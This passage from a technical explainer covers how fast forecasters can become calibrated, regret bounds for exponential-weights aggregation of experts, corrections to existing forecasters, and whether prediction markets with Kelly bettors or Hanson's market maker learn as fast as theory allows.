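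Each person is affected only by errors that cross their own threshold, so the decision loss can be much smaller than the standard calibration error. If 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 probabilities and each is 10 percentage points off, the standard calibration error is 0.1. Someone who earns 1 for guessing the weather correctly and 0 otherwise has a threshold of 50%, so only forecasts within 10 points of 50% can lead them to a worse guess, and their average loss is at most about 0.02.

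Hu and Wu's algorithm keeps the expected decision loss per forecast to the order of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, a faster rate than any algorithm can guarantee for the standard calibration error. The practical gain is smaller than the rate suggests. If the constant is 1, the bound falls to 0.05 after about 46,000 forecasts. Hart's simple $T^{2/3}$ bound also limits the decision loss to 0.05 after 64,000 forecasts, because that loss is at most twice the standard calibration error.

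The loss also scales with the stakes. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) describes an event planner who earns $100 from a dry picnic, loses $900 from a wet one and gets nothing for canceling. The payoffs span $1,000, so a decision loss of 0.05 allows an average loss of $50 per decision, half of what a dry picnic earns.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a weaker requirement. Its measure is the largest regret, over all bounded decision problems, that people could have from acting on the forecasts instead of taking the same action every day, such as always canceling. A good record on a single scoring rule, such as the Brier score, doesn't guarantee that this regret is low for everyone. The paper's algorithm does, because it keeps total regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts. If the constant is 1,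 average regret falls to 0.05 after about 400 forecasts. But low regret of this kind doesn't mean that people can take the probabilities literally. The forecaster who gives 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones has no regret by this measure, even though it rains every time the forecast is 75%.

### Groups and many outcomes

A forecaster can be calibrated overall while overstating the chance of rain in summer and understating it in winter. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of several groups of cases, which may overlap. If there are only a few groups, and the forecaster knows which ones each case belongs to before forecasting, it can run a separate algorithm for every combination of groups. Three yes-or-no groupings make eight combinations. If each combination needs the 5,720 forecasts from Hart's proof, the total is about 46,000.

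The problem is harder when group membership also depends on the forecast. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) proves a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ with just three groups. In its setup, the forecaster learns the true chance of rain each morning, and this chance cycles through a grid of values between 25% and 75%. The first group is the days when the forecast is clearly above the true chance, the second is the days when it is clearly below, and the third is the days when it is close.

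Noise leaves even honest forecasts about 150 rainy days off in total over 8,000 days with 20 different chances. Under the standard measure, a forecaster could offset some of this error by deliberately repeating a wrong number, as Dagan and colleagues' forecaster does. Here each such forecast falls into the first or second group, where the deliberate errors are all in the same direction and add up. The exponents below 2/3 therefore can't be achieved for this kind of calibration. The weather in this proof is simpler than the sequences behind the earlier lower bounds, since each day's rain is independent and its chance is known. For groups that don't depend on the forecast, Collina and colleagues obtained the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a number of groups that grows slowly with $T$.

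Calibration can take far more forecasts when each one covers many things at once. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain in ten cities and groups the days on which it gave the same ten numbers. In steps of 10%, there are about 26 billion possible forecasts, so hardly any would recur. Methods based on such grids need on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ forecasts for $d$ cities, up to a constant in the exponent. Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm needs on the order of $d^{1/\varepsilon}$, also up to a constant in the exponent. It stores weighted averages of past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on for successively older days, and picks its forecast at random from the stored averages using the same kind of weights. With the constants set to 1, an error of 0.1 for 100 cities takes $10^{20}$ forecasts instead of $10^{100}$.

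The same algorithm achieves the same rate for a single event with $d$ possible outcomes. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) showed that any method for this problem needs roughly $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ forecasts, or about 40,000 for 100 outcomes and an error of 0.1. A user who only needs each city's forecasts to be calibrated separately can avoid this requirement by running one algorithm per city.

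### Algorithms that do better on easy sequences

An algorithm may need fewer forecasts on ordinary data than in these worst cases. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that refines its grid only where it has enough data. The forecaster starts with a single interval from 0% to 100% and forecasts the midpoint, 50%. It splits an interval of width $w$ in half after using it about $L/w^2$ times, where $L$ grows with the logarithm of $T$. At that point the possible rounding error is about as large as the noise, so a finer grid is worthwhile. With 8,000 forecasts and no groups, $L$ is about 10, so the first interval splits after about 10 forecasts, and an interval of half the width splits after it has been used about 40 times.

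If the chance of rain stays fixed, only the intervals near it are used often enough to be split, and the total error is of order $\sqrt{T}$. If the chance changes between $J$ steady stretches, the total error is of order $\sqrt{JT}$, and it never exceeds the order of $T^{2/3}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average error over 8,000 forecasts is 0.011 with one stretch, 0.022 with four and 0.05 with 20, which is also the limit for any sequence of that length. The forecaster doesn't need to know $J$ in advance. In a mixed list of political and economic questions, every question may have a different chance, so the error may not fall below this general limit. It still can if known features of the questions predict those chances well and the groups capture these features.

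The reduction in forecasts is much larger with many outcomes. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues obtain a total error of order $n^{1/(s+2)}\,T^{(s+1)/(s+2)}$ for $n$ outcomes, up to logarithms, where $s$ is the number of independent directions in which the chances vary. It is 0 if the chances stay fixed, 1 if each day's chances are a mixture of the same two sets of chances, and $n-1$ if they can vary in every way. The table gives the number of forecasts needed for an error of 0.05, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

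| Outcomes | Fixed chances | Mixtures of two sets | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 480,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 320 million |
| 10 | 4,000 | 80,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth when it must also be calibrated within groups.

### Correcting an existing forecaster

None of these algorithms needs knowledge of the events, so their forecasts can be calibrated but useless. Someone who already has a skilled forecaster would rather keep its ability to tell cases apart and correct only its probabilities. Foster and Hart call this *calibeating*: beating a forecaster's Brier score by the calibration part of that score.

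Their method is to replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the next 70% becomes 40%. For a forecaster who uses $k$ different numbers, the corrected Brier score per forecast exceeds the original refinement score by at most

$$\frac{k}{T}\left(\ln\frac{T}{k}+1\right).$$

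The refinement score is what would remain if someone corrected all the labels in hindsight. The bound requires $k$ to be small compared with $T$. If every forecast is a different number, there are no earlier occasions to learn from, so the user has to round the forecasts first.

With 11 numbers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, the bound is 0.16 after 287 forecasts, 0.024 after 3,000 and 0.009 after 10,000. The correction is certain to improve the Brier score only if the calibration part of the original score is larger than the bound. This would require a typical error in the original probabilities of 40 percentage points after 287 forecasts and 16 points after 3,000. Smaller errors may be worth correcting, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain.

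*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that calibeating is as hard as keeping regret low separately for each number the forecaster uses. Its extension to $N$ forecasters does about as well as the best of them would after correction, and adds only a term proportional to $\log N$ to the total loss.

The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated. *Recalibration* requires a calibration error of at most $\varepsilon$ and an average Brier score at most $\varepsilon^2$ worse than that of the original forecasts. For an error of 0.05, the score can be at most 0.0025 worse. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, proved that this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ forecasts, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for the best earlier method. If the constant factors are 1, an error of 0.05 takes 8,000 forecasts instead of 160,000.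 The same number, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to achieve both calibration and calibeating if the original forecaster uses at most about $1/\varepsilon$ different values.

No method can improve on $1/\varepsilon^3$ by more than a constant factor, even when the original forecaster is perfect. In the lower-bound proof, the original forecasts are the true chances and cycle through a grid between 25% and 75%. With 11 chances in the grid, the forecaster needs about 650 forecasts before the error from noise alone falls to 0.05. A correction layer that must stay nearly as accurate as the original forecaster can't move far from the original forecasts, so their noise remains. Algorithms with exponents below 2/3 avoid some of this noise by making deliberately wrong forecasts, which the accuracy requirement rules out.

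Hu and colleagues also tested their method on a neural network that tells cats from dogs. They replayed 2,000 images 100 times, and halfway through they began flipping each label with a probability of 20%. Over the 200,000 forecasts, the network's calibration error was 0.154. Calibeating reduced it to 0.058 and recalibration to 0.012. Calibeating followed by recalibration had nearly the same error as recalibration alone, 0.013, and classified 82.4% of the images correctly, compared with 78.6% for recalibration alone. However, the test was far longer than any list of questions about world events.

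A correction layer for an AI forecaster would have much less data to learn from. An error of 0.05 requires 8,000 resolved questions, more than twice as many as Li and colleagues used. The layer is also supposed to see each outcome before correcting the next forecast, so its corrections lag if questions take months to resolve. With a short record, it makes sense to fit a simple curve from stated to corrected probabilities, because fitting two parameters takes less data than estimating a separate frequency for each stated probability. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gupta and Ramdas that uses Platt scaling to fit such a curve online and adds calibeating to obtain a worst-case guarantee.

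Forecasts near zero need extra care under the log score. If an AI forecaster has given 1% to 50 events and none has happened, the simple calibeating rule replaces its next 1% forecast with 0%. If that event then happens, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.98 to 1, but the log penalty becomes infinite. Versions of the rule for the log score therefore keep corrected forecasts away from 0 and 1.

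## How soon does a no-regret forecaster match the best expert?

A forecaster with many advisers rarely knows in advance which will turn out best. Regret measures how much worse the forecaster scores than the best adviser over the same forecasts. An algorithm can guarantee low regret after far fewer forecasts than calibration takes, particularly under the log and Brier scores.

### Exponential weights

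The standard algorithm is *exponential weights*, also called Hedge, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth around 1990. It keeps a weight for each of $N$ experts and has one setting, the learning rate $\eta$.

1. Start with a weight of $1/N$ for every expert.
2. In each round, forecast the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.
3. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss in the round.
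4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The next table shows the algorithm running for three days with three experts, the Brier score and $\eta = 2$. Each expert's weight that day is in parentheses.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | no | yes | |
| Expert A | 90% (0.33) | 30% (0.53) | 60% (0.62) | 0.26 |
| Expert B | 50% (0.33) | 50% (0.33) | 50% (0.28) | 0.75 |
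| Expert C | 20% (0.33) | 60% (0.15) | 90% (0.10) | 1.01 |
| Weighted average | 53% | 41% | 60% | 0.54 |

On the first day the experts lose 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the algorithm multiplies their weights by 0.98, 0.61 and 0.28. After rescaling, A has more than half the weight. C made the best forecast on the third day, so its weight then rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The regret over the three days is 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28.

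A higher learning rate $\eta$ shifts the weights faster. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I* that with a very large $\eta$ the algorithm copies whichever expert has the best record so far, and with an $\eta$ near zero it forecasts the plain average of the experts' forecasts.

### The bound for general losses

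Before rescaling in round $t$, the total weight shrinks from 1 to $S_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}$. The product of these factors over all $T$ rounds is the average of $e^{-\eta L_i}$ over the experts, where $L_i$ is the total loss of expert $i$. The best expert alone contributes $e^{-\eta L^*}/N$ to that average, so the product can't be smaller than this. Taking logarithms and adding the forecaster's own losses $\ell_t$ gives

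$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ell_t+\frac{1}{\eta}\ln S_t\right),$$

which *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) cites as a standard result. Everything now depends on the term in parentheses. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and are convex, meaning that an average forecast never costs more than the average of the experts' losses. A result called Hoeffding's lemma then limits the term to $\eta/8$ per round, so the regret is at most $\ln N/\eta + \eta T/8$. The first part is the cost of starting with the weight spread over all the experts, and the second is the cost of reacting to luck. They are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and the bound is then

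$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem from the field's main textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. For three days and three experts, the bound is 1.28. Even the worst expert in the example lost less than that, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance. A forecaster who doesn't know $T$ can lower the learning rate over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that with $\eta_t=\sqrt{4\ln N/t}$ the bound becomes $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, which is 41% larger.

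For some convex losses, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Suppose the loss is absolute error, one expert always says 100%, another always says 0%, and a fair coin decides whether it rains each day. Every forecaster then has an expected loss of $T/2$, while the luckier expert loses about $0.4\sqrt{T}$ less on average. The upper bound on regret for two experts is $0.59\sqrt{T}$.

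### Why curved losses are faster

In the coin example, a forecast of 50% has an absolute error of 0.5, the same as the experts' average. Its Brier score is only 0.25, although the experts' average is still 0.5. Pfitzner and colleagues use the general identity behind this: the squared error of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the experts' squared errors, minus the weighted variance of their forecasts. A forecaster risks backing the wrong expert only when the experts disagree, which is also when averaging reduces the error most. With a suitable learning rate, this reduction at least offsets the error added by reacting to luck, so the term in parentheses above is never positive. That leaves $(\ln N)/\eta$, which doesn't grow with $T$. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) builds its more complex forecasters on this constant bound.

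For the log score there is a direct proof. Let $P_i$ be the product of the probabilities that expert $i$ gave to what happened on each day. The expert's total log score is $-\ln P_i$. Now mix the experts equally:

$$P=\frac{P_1+\dots+P_N}{N}\ \ge\ \frac{P_i}{N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln P\ \le\ -\ln P_i+\ln N.$$

A forecaster can achieve a total log score of exactly $-\ln P$ by announcing each day the mixture's probability of rain given the weather so far. That probability is the average of the experts' forecasts, with each expert weighted by the probability it gave to the weather so far. Expert $i$'s weight is therefore proportional to $e^{-L_i}$. These are exponential weights with $\eta=1$, and the forecaster's regret is at most $\ln N$ however long the sequence is.

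The mixture of the almanac and the barometer rule from the first ten-day example has a total log score of 6.37, which is 0.26 more than the barometer rule's. This difference can be at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

The starting weights don't have to be equal. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that the regret against an expert with starting weight $w$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$, using a market in which each trader's wealth serves as the weight. A forecaster could give half the weight to one trusted expert and split the rest equally among 99 others. The bound on regret against the trusted expert would fall from 4.6 to 0.7, while the bound for each of the others would rise only to 5.3.

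The Brier score permits a learning rate of 2, but then the plain weighted average isn't quite good enough for the proof. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, keep the same weights and combine the forecasts $p_i$ differently. For two outcomes their forecast is

$$p=\frac12+\frac14\ln\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-2(1-p_i)^2}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-2p_i^2}}.$$

On the first day of the example this gives 51.9% instead of 53.3%. The regret is at most $(\ln N)/2$, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant. (Vovk and Zhdanov add up the squared errors for both outcomes, as Brier did, so their bound is $\ln N$.) With the plain average, the guarantee requires a learning rate of 1/2, and the bound is four times as large, at $2\ln N$.

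### One hundred experts and 1,000 questions

With 100 experts, the three bounds come to the following.

| Loss | Total regret after 1,000 questions | Per question | Questions for 0.05 | Questions for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, from 0 to 1 | 48 | 0.048 | 922 | 23,026 |
| Log score | 4.6 | 0.0046 | 93 | 461 |
| Brier score | 2.3 | 0.0023 | 47 | 231 |

Extra experts cost little. With 10,000 instead of 100, the log and Brier bounds only double.

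The figures in the last two columns aren't directly comparable with those for calibration, because a steady gap of five percentage points between forecasts and frequencies adds only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the Brier score. The Brier bound falls to 0.0025 after about 920 questions, whereas Hart's proof needed 5,720 forecasts to bring the calibration error down to 0.05.

The bounds also assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) studies forecasts of temperature and rain two to six weeks ahead. One forecast every two weeks gives only 26 in a year of evaluation, and the forecaster has to issue several before seeing the first outcome. If outcomes arrive $D$ rounds late, the worst-case regret for general losses grows in proportion to $\sqrt{D+1}$. For ten experts and 26 forecasts, the general bound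 without delay is 0.21 per forecast, and a delay of two rounds would raise it to roughly 0.36. Flaspohler and colleagues reduce the added regret by using estimates of the missing losses, which helps when the estimates are good.

### What low regret leaves out

Regret measures a forecaster's performance only relative to the experts. If 5% of a certain kind of bank fail each year and all 100 experts put the chance at 1%, the algorithm also forecasts 1%, so it has no regret but understates the risk fivefold. A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the experts' forecasts. Pfitzner and colleagues found a spell of about ten days one December in Chamonix, in the French Alps, when nine of their eleven experts forecast temperatures that were too high, so any weighted average of those nine would also have been too high.

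Under the log score, an expert who gives 0% to an event that happens permanently loses all its weight, however good its other forecasts are. The mixture's score stays finite only if another expert with positive weight gave the event a positive probability. If every expert says 0.1% and the event happens, the mixture loses 6.9 on that question, more than the 4.6 by which it can trail the best expert over all 1,000 questions. This loss adds nothing to the regret, because the experts lose just as much. Low total regret therefore doesn't rule out large losses on a few rare events.

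Neither low regret nor calibration implies the other. Suppose it rains on half of the days, and the only experts are one who always says 30% and one who always says 90%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.29 per day against 0.41, so a forecaster using exponential weights soon settles close to 30%. The regret per forecast goes to zero or below, but the calibration error per forecast stays near 0.2. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but if another expert says 90% on wet days and 10% on dry ones, that forecaster's regret is 0.24 per day, or 240 after 1,000 days.

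### When the best expert changes

All of these bounds compare the forecaster with a single expert over the whole period. Exponential weights depend on total past losses, so they adjust slowly when a different expert becomes the best. With $\eta=2$, an expert that trails by 10 in total Brier score has about two billionths of the leader's weight. If it then beats the leader by 0.25 a day, it takes 40 days to catch up. In the December spell at Chamonix, two experts forecast the cold about right, but their earlier losses kept their weights near zero throughout.

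*Fixed share* speeds up the switch. After each round, the algorithm takes a small share of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all the experts. With a share of 1% and 100 experts, no weight falls below 0.0001, and the expert in the example catches up in about 18 days. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) proves a bound for general losses that compares the forecaster with the best *sequence* of experts with at most $m$ changes. The idea is to treat every such sequence as an expert. Each change then adds $\ln N$ for the choice of the new expert and roughly $1+\ln(T/m)$ for the choice of the day. The mixture proof extends to these sequences under the log score, and half of its bound applies to the Brier score. The table gives the resulting bounds per question for 100 experts and 1,000 questions.

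| Changes of best expert | General losses | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.172 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.107 | 0.053 |

These figures assume the forecaster set the share to suit the actual number of changes. Under the log score, each change adds more than twice as much to the forecaster's regret as initially finding the best of 100 experts.

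Devaine and colleagues tested fixed share on hourly electricity demand in Slovakia, with 35 experts and 1,095 days of data. Its root mean squared error was 27.8 megawatts, compared with 30.4 for the best single expert. Some breaks are too large for any existing expert to handle. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) reports that the weights shifted sharply when the lockdown began, and that a few new experts joined the combination only then.

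### Measured regret

Vovk and Zhdanov ran their algorithm on betting odds, which they converted into probabilities. One data set had 6,473 English football matches and eight bookmakers, and the other had 10,087 tennis matches and four bookmakers. The table shows the best bookmaker's largest lead over each method at any point, in total Brier score on their doubled scale.

| Method | Football | Bound | Tennis | Bound |
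|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vovk's algorithm | 1.16 | 2.08 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Weighted average, learning rate with the best guarantee | 1.66 | 11.09 | 2.45 | 5.55 |
| Weighted average, Vovk's learning rate | 1.13 | no fixed bound | 1.11 | no fixed bound |
| Copying the leader so far | 2.80 | none | 1.56 | none |
| Plain average | 2.54 | none | 3.79 | none |

The bound for Vovk's algorithm is close to the observed regret, especially in tennis, where the largest regret is about 0.0001 per match. The weighted average did slightly better with a learning rate for which it has no fixed bound than with the one that minimizes its bound. *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* (2019) also found similar losses for Vovk's method and the weighted average, though their bounds differ fourfold. The odds are an easy case for every method because bookmakers mostly agree, and even copying the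 leader added little loss.

Studies of weather and electricity demand report average errors, which are comparable within each row of the next table.

| Series | Experts | Plain average | Best single expert | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, France (°C) | 11 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| Temperature, India (°C) | 5 | 0.699 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Electricity, Slovakia (megawatts) | 35 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 30.5 |
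| Electricity, France (gigawatts) | 24 | 0.724 | 0.782 | 0.718 |

The first row comes from Pfitzner and colleagues and covers 33 weather stations over three and a half years. The second comes from *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which used Vovk's algorithm to combine AI and conventional weather models. *AdaWeather* scored whole probability distributions, in effect adding up a Brier score for every possible temperature threshold. The electricity rows come from Devaine and colleagues and use the learning rate that turned out best in hindsight. In three of the four rows, the algorithm beat the best expert because the experts' errors partly canceled when their forecasts were averaged, so its regret was negative.

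The general bound is too loose to be useful for such series. In the Slovak data, demand never exceeded 1,020 megawatts, so the bound must allow for squared errors of up to 1,020². It guarantees only that the algorithm's typical error stays below about 210 megawatts, nearly seven times what Devaine and colleagues measured. The comparison is approximate because some experts made no forecast on some days. The learning rate that minimizes this bound is also far too low. At that rate, a typical day's error multiplies an expert's weight by about 0.9999, so after three years the forecast is still almost the plain average of the experts' forecasts.

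The bound under curved losses is more informative. If Indian temperatures span 60 degrees, Vovk's algorithm can do at most 0.07 degrees a day worse than the best of five experts over two years of daily forecasts. It actually did about 0.05 degrees a day better than the best expert.

*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) weights several models of COVID-19 incidence with EXP3, a relative of Hedge. EXP3 picks one model at random in each round and updates only that model's weight. It suits problems in which the forecaster never learns how the other choices would have done. With case counts, the errors of all the models are known, so Hedge could use them all to update the weights.

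### Algorithms for easy data

Measured regret is usually far below the general bound, partly because the atmosphere is not adversarial, as Pfitzner and colleagues remark. The experts' losses also tend to be close together, while the bound allows for them to differ by the maximum in every round.

Some algorithms have regret bounds that shrink when the data are easy. The bound against a given expert depends on the squared difference between that expert's loss and the weighted average of all the experts' losses, summed over all rounds. If the differences are about 0.1 instead of 1, the bound for 100 experts and 1,000 questions falls from 0.048 to roughly 0.005, leaving constants aside. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how large the differences will be. *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018) tested an adaptive version of Vovk's algorithm on football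 odds from nine bookmakers, and the algorithm finished with negative regret.

An algorithm with a better bound can still make worse forecasts. Pfitzner and colleagues compared three algorithms of this adaptive kind with exponential weights, whose learning rate they also adjusted to the observed losses. One of the three had a slightly lower error than exponential weights (1.26 °C versus 1.27 °C), but the other two had higher errors, at 1.31 °C and 1.38 °C.

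All four algorithms improved when Pfitzner and colleagues changed the rule for weighting experts. Under the new rule, an expert gains weight if moving the combined forecast toward its own would have reduced the error, even if its own record is poor. The benchmark becomes the best fixed mixture of experts, which had an error of 1.23 °C, and the algorithms came within 0.02 °C of it. Each also beat the best single expert, even when using only the previous 60 days of data.

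## Do prediction markets learn as fast as the theory allows?

A prediction market could in principle reweight forecasters as exponential weights does, without anyone running the algorithm. Traders who forecast well win money from those who forecast badly, so they can place larger bets and have more influence on later prices. Under some strong assumptions, this gives market prices the same guarantee that the mixture proof gives a forecaster under the log score.

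### From a price to a probability

Someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance expects to gain by buying a contract that pays $1 if it happens for 32 cents, and someone who thinks the chance is 20% expects to gain by selling at that price. On Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, some traders post offers and others accept them. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, "yes" cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72 cents. Buying "no" at 72 cents amounts to selling "yes" at 28 cents, so the prices implied a chance between 28% and 32%. Only $33.60 worth of "yes" was available at 32 cents, and the next offer was at 33 cents.

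The price also depends on how much each trader bets. The economist Charles Manski showed that if traders care only about expected profit and stake everything they have, a price of $p$ is consistent with an average belief anywhere from $p^2$ to $2p-p^2$. At 30 cents, that range is 9% to 51%.

### The Kelly-bettor theorem

The price becomes a weighted average of beliefs if traders follow the *Kelly rule*, which is to stake the share of their wealth that maximizes its expected logarithm. In the long run, wealth grows faster under this rule than under any other. A trader who believes the chance of "yes" is $p$ stakes a share $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of their wealth on "yes" if the price $m$ is below $p$, and a share $(m-p)/m$ on "no" if it is above $p$.

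Suppose Ann has $600 and believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, while Bob has $400 and believes the chance is 20%. The price that balances their bets is 50 cents. Ann stakes 40% of her money, $240, and buys 480 "yes" contracts. Bob stakes 60% of his, also $240, and buys 480 "no" contracts. If the event happens, Ann ends up with $840 and Bob with $160. If they hold the same beliefs about the next event, the price will be 62 cents, because Ann now has 84% of the money.

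Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this works for any number of traders. The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth, and each trader's wealth is multiplied by $p/m$ if the event happens and by $(1-p)/(1-m)$ if it doesn't. After many markets, a trader who started with a share $w$ of all the money has a share of

$$w\,e^{L-L_i},$$

where $L$ is the total log score of the market prices and $L_i$ is the trader's own. Nobody can own more than all the money, so this share is at most 1. The market's total log score is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$ worse than the trader's.

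If the best trader starts with 1% of the money, the market's total log score can fall behind that trader's by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of a log score with natural logarithms), no matter how many markets follow. The same limit applies to a forecaster who starts with equal weights on 100 experts.

The trader still needs time to gain influence. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, this trader knows it, and everyone else says 60%. The trader's log score is better by about 0.022 per market on average, so the trader needs roughly 210 markets to own half of the money and move the price to 65%.

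Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs spread at random between 0% and 100%. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders at that point were those who believed the chance was about two thirds. The price followed the observed frequency closely even though no trader updated their beliefs.

### Which assumptions fail?

The theorem relies on these assumptions:

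- Every trader uses the Kelly rule in every market.
- All trades happen at a single price that balances the bets, and traders ignore their own effect on it.
- Nobody pays fees, so trading only moves money from one trader to another.
- Each market pays out before the next one opens, and nobody adds or withdraws money.

Like any regret bound, it also compares the market only with the people who trade in it.

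The first assumption is unrealistic. The median transaction on Kalshi was $35, and Bürgi and colleagues think stakes this small are very unlikely to follow the Kelly rule. Many professional gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount to reduce risk. A trader who stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount has the same influence on the price as a full Kelly bettor with a fifth of the wealth. When all 100 simulated traders did this, the price kept swinging instead of settling. It behaved like an average of past outcomes in which the latest 17 rounds had half the weight.

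Fees matter most for cheap contracts. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged the person accepting an offer $0.07\,P(1-P)$ dollars per contract at a price of $P$ dollars. This fee is about a third of a cent at both 5 and 95 cents, so it adds almost 7% to the cost of a 5-cent contract but less than 0.4% to the cost of a 95-cent one.

A bookmaker's margin can move prices much further. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) studies Kelly bettors who face a profit-seeking bookmaker. In one example, half of the bettors believe the chance is around 25%, the other half around 75%, and the bookmaker believes it is 50%. The bookmaker's most profitable price for either side of the bet is between 63 and 71 cents, although the average belief is 50%.

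On a real exchange, thousands of markets are open at once, winnings stay locked up until each market pays out, and new customers keep arriving with money. Even so, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket accounts made 76.5% of all profits. According to The Jerusalem Post, Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues attributed most of the movement of prices toward the right answer to about 3% of Polymarket's traders. Both findings fit the idea that informed traders have more influence, but the theorem also requires them to keep outperforming other traders. Akey and colleagues found that traders' results persisted only modestly from month to month, and warned that even this might reflect which traders stay in the sample.

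### Hanson's automated market maker

A market with few traders may have no offers to accept. The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with an automated market maker that always quotes a price. Suppose a question has $N$ possible outcomes, and the market maker has so far sold $q_i$ contracts on outcome $i$. It keeps track of the cost function

$$C(q)=b\,\ln\left(e^{q_1/b}+\dots+e^{q_N/b}\right),$$

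where $b$ is a constant that the operator chooses. A trader who wants to buy contracts pays the resulting increase in $C$. The current price of outcome $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{e^{q_1/b}+\dots+e^{q_N/b}},$$

so the prices always add up to 1.

With two outcomes and $b=100$, both prices start at 50 cents. Buying 50 "yes" contracts costs $28.09, or about 56 cents each, and raises the price to 62 cents. If the event happens, the buyer makes a profit of $21.91, which is $b$ times the improvement in log score from raising the forecast from 50% to 62%. Every trader who holds their contracts until the market settles makes money in this way if they improved the previous forecast, and loses money if they made it worse.

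Together, the traders receive $b$ times the increase in the logarithm of the correct outcome's price. That price starts at $1/N$ and can't exceed 1, so the operator loses at most $b\ln N$. In the example, the maximum loss is $69.31.

The prices follow the same formula as exponential weights, in which an expert with total loss $L_i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$. Each outcome corresponds to an expert, the number of contracts sold on that outcome corresponds to $-L_i$, and $1/b$ corresponds to the learning rate $\eta$. A small $b$ therefore makes prices react strongly to each trade. The operator's maximum loss, $b\ln N$, corresponds to the term $(\ln N)/\eta$ in the regret bound.

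Despite the shared formula, this guarantee limits how much money the operator can lose, not how inaccurate the prices can be. The market maker sets prices in response to trades, so if the traders are wrong, the prices are wrong too. The operator also has to pay the subsidy again for each new question, while the 4.6 nats in the Kelly theorem cover a whole sequence. A thousand two-outcome markets with $b=100$ could cost the operator up to $69,315.

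### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) uses a market to forecast mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or disproved. The traders are computer programs, including every trading strategy that runs in polynomial time. A program *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The algorithm gives each program a budget and sets each day's prices so that all the programs together can gain almost nothing.

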